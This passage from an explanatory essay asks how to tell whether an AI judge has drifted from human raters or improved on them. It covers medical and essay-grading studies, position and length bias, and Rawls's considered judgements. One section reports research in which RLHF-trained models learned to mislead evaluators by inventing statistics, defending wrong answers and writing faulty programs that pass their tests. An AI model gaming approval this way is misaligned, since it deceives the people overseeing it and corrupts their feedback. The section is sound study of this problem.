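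The best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. To count as a match, a judge's expected score had to fall within 0.2 points of the clinicians' with at least 95% probability. A judge could therefore match the clinicians on average while scoring individual answers differently. GPT-5 was consistently harsher than the clinicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro more lenient. Combining several judges raised the number of matches only to five.

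No judge matched the clinicians in rating the potential for demographic bias. The clinicians saw it in some answers, while nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score. The clinicians might have been too quick to see bias, and the study had no independent reference to rule that out. But a judge that gives every answer full marks can't tell a biased answer from an unbiased one, so it couldn't replace the clinicians on this criterion even if most of the answers were fine. The judges did not fail in the same way on local context, so a lack of knowledge about Rwanda probably isn't the whole explanation.

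The clinicians were also biased, and were much more likely to score an answer higher if a person wrote it, with an odds ratio of 2.65. (An odds ratio of 1 would mean no preference.) For Gemini and GPT-5, the odds ratios for answers from their own model families were 1.66 and 1.23. The clinicians' preference may be partly justified, because a clinician may know things about local practice that a model doesn't. Several AI judges were more biased than the clinicians towards longer answers. A standard increase in length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.2 for the clinicians and GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini.

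Other medical studies have found much closer agreement, perhaps because they asked narrower questions. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's HealthBench, in which GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria assessed. For each case, doctors had written specific requirements for a good answer, such as naming a medicine and its dose, and the judge only had to say whether an answer met them. Much of its task was therefore factual checking. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a small OpenAI model using an established scoring guide also agreed closely with human raters on the quality of clinical summaries, with a score of 0.82 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

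AI judges can differ in severity even when they are given detailed requirements. The three judges in *HealthBench-Psych* ranked 20 models in almost the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them 0.077 above the overall average of 0.524, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.045 below it. A hospital that approved any model scoring above 0.55 could approve different models depending on which judge it used.

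Most of the judges in the Rwandan study also gave ratings further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English. The judges were still at least 75 times cheaper than the clinicians, who cost about $9 per answer. The savings are largest where clinicians are scarce, but in Rwanda those places are also where health workers are likely to need advice in Kinyarwanda.

### Middling marks and polished essays

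University essays have no answer key except the marks that academics give them. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 officially marked psychology essays from three British universities. The researchers tried 27 kinds of prompt for each model, some with the full marking criteria and the usual spread of marks, and kept the best. The models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the official one for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

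The models agreed much more closely with one another than with the academics. They also favoured middling marks. When academics gave an essay 75, every model's mark was several points lower on average, and when academics gave 50, it was several points higher. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, said in the University of Cambridge's announcement (2026) that relying on the models would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance".

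Part of this pattern could come from random error in the academics' marks. An essay with a very high mark is more likely than others to have had a generous marker, so anyone who marks it again will tend to give it less. Suppose the average mark is 60 and two academics' marks have a correlation of 0.6. For essays that the first academic marked at 75, the second academic's average mark would be

$$60+0.6\times(75-60)=69$$

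The second academic would look biased towards the middle by the same test, although she gives high and low marks as readily as the first. With the same correlation, a marker who knew each essay's true quality would give marks with about 77% of the spread of the academics' marks ($\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$). In OpRaise's results, the models' spread ranged from 47% to 82%. The lowest figure, for Gemini at Cambridge, suggests that at least some models avoid high and low marks, so error of this kind probably doesn't explain everything.

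The models' tendency to reward polished style is better evidence that their standard differed from the academics'. They gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences. The effects were small, but these features had almost no relation to the academics' marks. Random error in the academics' marks would have weakened such a relation without removing it, so the academics were probably judging something else.

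Whether the models' preference for style is a fault depends on what the university wants its marks to reward. OpRaise treats academic judgement as the standard because universities and students accept it, though it acknowledges that official marks are imperfect. Some of the students in its focus groups said they would feel cheated if an AI marked their work, and more accurate marking wouldn't remove that objection. If a university decided that a wide vocabulary deserves credit, some of the models' extra marks would be an improvement. But it would have to say so in its marking criteria before students wrote their essays.

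## How to test for drift or improvement, and what cannot be checked

Once a developer has decided what the labels should capture, it must still work out whether the AI judge or the human raters capture it better. A university with written marking criteria, for example, still has to find out whether a model or an academic applies them better. Five tests can help show this, and each needs a batch of disagreements.

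| Test | Result that favours drift | Result that favours improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare both verdicts with later facts or outcomes | The raters are right more often, and the judge's errors lean one way | The judge is right more often |
| Let experts decide without knowing whose verdict is whose | The experts side with the raters, and fault the judge for the same thing each time | The experts side with the judge and point to things the raters missed |
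| Ask the same raters again with more time and evidence | The raters keep their answers | The raters move to the judge's answer without having seen it |
| Change something irrelevant and run the judge again | The judge's verdict shifts in a consistent direction | The judge's verdict holds where the raters' verdicts shift |
| Ask the people affected | They side with the raters | They side with the judge |

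Any of these results can mislead.

### Later facts and outcomes

Outcomes are the best evidence where they exist, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. The judge and the raters must give their verdicts before anyone knows the result.

Sound advice sometimes turns out badly through bad luck, so a handful of outcomes proves little. We can also usually observe outcomes only for advice that somebody followed. Suppose a judge prefers a reply telling a user to see a doctor about a sore knee, and the raters prefer one telling him to rest it for a week. If he sees the doctor and recovers, nobody learns what a week's rest would have done. A developer could give the two replies to different users at random, but only where neither reply could do much harm.

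### Experts who don't know whose verdict is whose

Experts may recognise a model's verdict by its prose style even when the names are hidden, so someone should rewrite both sides' reasons in the same style and at the same length.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a blind review of 40 proofs on which AI judges and human graders disagreed about whether the proof should pass. GPT-5.5 graded the proofs again without seeing either side's score, and agreed with the judges on 18 (45%) and with the humans on 22. This result is hard to interpret. With only 40 proofs, the true rate of agreement with the judges could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, and GPT-5.5 may share the judges' biases because it is also a language model. The researchers take the result only as a sign that most of the disputes were not clear-cut mistakes by the judges.

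Many of the disputes came from the scoring form. Human graders could give a proof a 4 or a 5, but the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 counted as a pass. A judge that found a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6. Of the 45 proofs the judges passed and the humans failed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. A better form would have prevented such disputes, so an adjudicator would not have had to settle them.

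Experts can settle only the part of a value question that falls within their expertise. A surgeon knows how often an operation fails but has no special knowledge of how much risk a patient should accept.

### Rawls on judgements worth trusting

Asking raters again helps only if we have reason to trust the second answer more than the first. The philosopher John Rawls set out such reasons in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he proposed testing moral principles by checking whether they reproduce the "considered judgments" of competent people.

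For Rawls, a competent person has ordinary intelligence and knows the facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for her own prejudices, and can imagine what each interest means to the people who have it. Her competence doesn't depend on which verdict she reaches, so a developer who followed Rawls couldn't identify competent raters by checking which ones agree with the AI judge.

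Even a competent person's judgement counts as considered only under certain conditions. The ones in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* that matter most for raters are these:

- She has nothing to fear or gain from her answer.
- She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
- She feels certain.
- Competent people have judged similar cases the same way at other times and places.
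- She did not reach her answer by consciously applying an ethical principle.

Ordinary preference labels meet few of these conditions. A crowdworker may fear that the platform will reject unusual answers, and a rater who compares two replies in two minutes hasn't heard anyone else's view. Giving raters more time and evidence, and paying them the same whatever they answer, can fix some of this.

The condition about principles is there because the judgements are meant to test principles, and a judgement can't test a principle if it comes from applying it. An AI judge that follows a written constitution breaks this condition by design, and so does a human rater who follows a detailed rubric. Their labels can be used to check whether they applied the rule consistently, but not whether it is a good rule.

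The demand for stability also limits what asking again can achieve. If a third of competent people decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest can't say, Rawls counts none of their answers as considered judgements. Plank would call this label variation and record the split. Either way, the developer has no single answer to measure the judge against.

### The MT-Bench experiment

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test similar to asking raters again. In it, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Whenever a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, she saw GPT-4's explanation and could call it reasonable and keep her choice, call it reasonable and change her choice, or call it wrong.

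Raters called GPT-4's judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. If both figures are shares of all the cases shown, raters most often (41%) found GPT-4's view reasonable but kept their original choice. That fits the view that many of these questions have more than one acceptable answer.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgements may help people make better ones, but the 34% could equally reflect persuasion. They describe no comparison group that reviewed its choices without seeing GPT-4's judgements, and some raters who had misread an answer would have noticed on a second look. They also did not measure how often raters would give up a correct choice after reading a fluent argument for the wrong one. GPT-4 could have supplied such arguments. Elsewhere in the paper, it accepted a wrong maths answer in 14 of 20 trials with its standard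 prompt, and it was sometimes misled on problems it could solve when asked separately.

Later studies give more reason to suspect persuasion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, though it didn't test people with expert knowledge. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had filled in, on a task with factual answers. Those who liked AI more left more of its errors uncorrected. The quality of the AI labels in the first three tables had no effect on how people treated the next seven, so seeing early mistakes didn't make them more careful.

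### Separating correction from persuasion

A better experiment would start with disputed questions whose answers the researchers know and the raters don't. It could run as follows:

1. Choose disputes in which the rater was wrong about as often as she was right.
2. Assign the raters at random to three groups. One simply looks again, one sees the evidence without a verdict (the kind of help that worked best for Jain and colleagues), and one reads an argument for the answer she rejected.
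3. Have the same model write every argument, at the same length, whether the answer it defends is right or wrong. Don't tell raters who wrote it.
4. Compare how often raters switch when they were wrong with how often they switch when they were right.
5. Ask again a week later, without the argument, and add some new questions of the same kind.

The comparison in step 4 matters most. If 200 raters read an argument and half of them were right beforehand, all three results in the table would appear as "34% changed their choice".

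| | Wrong raters who switch | Right raters who switch | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correction | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 76% |
| Pure persuasion | 34 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 50% |
| Harmful persuasion | 20 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 36% |

The group that only looks again shows how many corrections raters would have made anyway. The retest shows whether raters learned something they can use on a new question or just gave in.

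When the right answer isn't known, researchers can randomly assign raters to read an argument for reply A or one for reply B. If each group moves towards the reply its argument supports, the new answers mostly reflect what the raters read. If both groups move towards A, the raters probably found something in the case they were judging. This still doesn't prove that the move was a correction. Good reasons are supposed to persuade people, and deciding which changes of mind count as corrections requires an assumption about values of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

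### Verdicts that change for no good reason

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges from 2023 changed their verdicts when two similar answers swapped places. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Verdicts stayed the same 86% of the time on maths and coding questions, but only 42% of the time on writing and 36% on the humanities, where there is usually no answer key to check them against.

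A changed verdict isn't always a sign of bias. A judge with no preference between two near-identical answers still has to pick one, and the choice matters little. When one of the answers came from a much weaker model, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same after the swap 98.8% of the time. The direction of the changes is more informative. In another check, the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating every list item in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each judged the padded version better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

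Varying the labels attached to the material is also useful, especially if the blind adjudicator is a language model. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave judges true, misleading and placebo labels. Misleading labels hardly affected the judges under the basic prompt, but one small Qwen model followed them almost completely when prompted in a different way.

Passing such checks shows only that a judge is consistent. A judge that always chose the reply with more commas would pass every swap test. The change also has to be irrelevant to quality, since cutting a reply to half its length may remove a step the user needed. Raters should see the same altered pairs as the judge, because order and length affect people's choices too.

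### The people affected

Suppose a school's chatbot answers pupils who are being bullied. Raters prefer replies that involve the parents, and the AI judge prefers replies that keep what the pupil says private. If most pupils and most parents agreed with the judge after hearing how each approach tends to work out, that would be good evidence of improvement. More likely, pupils would side with the judge and parents with the raters, and the school would then have to look at each group's answers separately.

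Rawls wants everyone concerned to state their case, but he excludes judgements by anyone who stands to gain from the result. Under his conditions, pupils and parents would both be witnesses, and somebody without a stake would decide. The argument from standing is incompatible with this arrangement because it entitles pupils to a share in the decision as well as a hearing. Before running the test, a developer has to choose whether to treat pupils as witnesses or as people with a say in the decision, because the same survey results mean different things in each case.

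### When human approval moves away from the truth

Blind adjudication, asking again and consulting the people affected all assume that people can recognise the better answer when they look at it properly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can make this harder.

They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. For the questions, they used one reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another from people's evaluations of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. People then judged answers from before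 and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

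Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. Laziness doesn't explain this, because evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The model had learned to invent convincing statistics and to argue for wrong answers without contradicting itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but usually failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

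When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause. The study used models with about seven billion parameters and gave evaluators limited time. Evaluators on the question-answering task used their full three minutes, so more time might have helped, but the study didn't test that.

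Later work has not found a dependable way to help evaluators. Jain and colleagues, reviewing earlier attempts, note that a model trained to criticise answers outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In Shi and colleagues' 2026 study, raters with AI help corrected fewer of the model's errors.

These results weaken the assumption that human ratings keep training in line with human values. Suppose an AI judge keeps applying the same sound standard while a model learns to win over its human raters. The judge will disagree with the raters more and more, and a developer who watches only the agreement rate will conclude that the judge is drifting. Wen and colleagues could tell what had happened because they had unit tests and answers set by people with no time limit. A model trained on an AI judge's approval could learn to exploit the judge in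 the same way, and developers would need the same kind of outside check to notice.

### Shared errors and answers nobody can verify

Tests that start from disagreements, as Nahum and colleagues' review did, miss the mistakes that the judge and raters share. On about 22% of Shi and colleagues' items, neither the unassisted humans nor Claude Sonnet was right. The items were chosen to be hard, so the share would be lower in everyday use. Checking a random sample of items the judge and raters agreed on helps if the checker has better information than they did, but an expert who learned from the same mistaken textbook will confirm the error.

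Some answers are too hard for any available expert to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even specialist lawyers would need a very long time to review. The paper's goal is feedback as good as a person could give if she understood all the AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect. This standard resembles Rawls's considered judgement, but nobody can meet it, so there is no direct way to compare a judge's verdicts with it.

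The paper proposes having a second AI system look for flaws. Once the system points to three lines of a contract, a lawyer can quickly tell whether they say what the client wanted, even if she could never have found them herself. In a debate, two copies of a system would show a human the flaws in each other's answers. According to Jain and colleagues, debate has helped only when the debaters knew things that the human didn't, which is the situation here. But if neither system objects, the lawyer can't tell whether the contract is sound or both systems missed the same flaw.

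### Raters who ask a language model

A comparison with human raters means little if the raters are passing on a language model's answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that some of the others had missed such answers. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a popular recruitment site, admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

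These figures are for written answers, and the share for preference labels could be higher or lower. Clicking a button takes less effort than writing, so raters have less reason to cheat. But cheating would be harder to detect, because a click has no writing style to examine, and the researchers in the survey mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast answers.

A modest amount of copying could make a judge look much more human. Suppose a judge agrees with honest raters 75% of the time and with raters who copy from a similar model 95% of the time. If 30% of raters copy, measured agreement is

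$$0.7\times0.75+0.3\times0.95=0.81$$

The judge gains six points without getting any closer to what people think. Asking the same raters again wouldn't reveal this, because they could consult the same model again.

Precautions may keep most crowdworkers from passing on a language model's answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) disabled copying and pasting, screened for bots and gave 165 American crowdworkers only 20 texts per task. The crowdworkers agreed with the original human coders less than language models did. If most of them had been passing on a good model's answers, they would probably have agreed with the coders about as often as the models did. Their labels were probably their own, but less reliable than the models' labels. Velutharambath and colleagues caution that measures like these reduce the use of language models without eliminating it. Supervised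 in-person sessions would be safer but much more expensive.

### Values without outcomes, and opinions that move

No later event shows whether a chatbot should have been frank or gentle with a dying man. His family may report that he was calmer, but somebody still has to decide how much calm is worth compared with knowing the truth. More data can help predict how patients will feel, but it doesn't answer that question.

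The human standard may also change. Yeh and colleagues list change over time as a problem with human feedback, and chatbots could cause some of it. Suppose that 40% of people prefer gentle replies to frank ones today, and that 70% do after five years of talking to gentle chatbots. A judge that always preferred gentle replies would go from disagreeing with most people to agreeing with most of them without changing, and earlier complaints that it had drifted would look mistaken by the later standard.

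Dated records of people's views would at least reveal any change. Comparing people who use chatbots a lot with people who rarely do would hint at the cause, although the two groups differ in other ways. A long experiment that randomly assigned people to different chatbots would be better evidence. But even proof that chatbots had changed people's minds wouldn't show that their new views were worse. Novels and friendships also change people's minds, and those changes aren't always harmful.

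### One disagreement, five tests

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her father, who is 79, has early dementia and still drives. One reply advises her to book a driving assessment and let him keep his keys until then. The other advises her to take the keys today. Of 30 raters, 18 prefer the assessment. The AI judge prefers taking the keys, here and in most similar cases.

Researchers follow 500 families who wait for an assessment. Five of the drivers crash during the wait, and two of those five injure someone else. These figures show that the judge's explanation was wrong to call a crash "likely" and that several raters were wrong to assume there was no danger. They don't show whether two injuries outweigh several weeks of independence for 500 people.

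Ten geriatricians then review the two verdicts without knowing their source. They all agree that an assessment identifies most of the drivers who are dangerous. Six would let the father keep his keys and four would not, and their reasons are about how much risk is acceptable, not about medicine.

The raters look again with the crash figures but without the judge's verdict. Three of those who chose the assessment realise they had missed the word "dementia" and switch, which leaves the raters split 15 to 15. When researchers show half of the raters an argument for one side and the other half an argument for the other side, each half moves towards the argument it read.

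The judge's verdict stays the same when the replies are reordered or made equal in length. It becomes less strict when the driver is a mother instead of a father and nothing else changes. The developer can correct that bias, but the judge still favours taking the keys in most cases, whether the driver is a mother or a father.

Finally, the researchers ask the people affected. Most drivers with early dementia want the assessment first, while most parents of young children on the same streets want the keys taken away. The drivers' sons and daughters are divided.

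The tests have found three slips, an exaggerated risk and a bias about sex. They haven't settled how much danger to strangers justifies taking away a man's car before anyone has tested his driving. The judge has drifted if the labels are meant to reflect what drivers with dementia want, but it has improved on the raters if they are meant to minimize injuries to other people. If the developer never chose between those aims, even another thousand ratings wouldn't settle whether the judge has drifted or improved.
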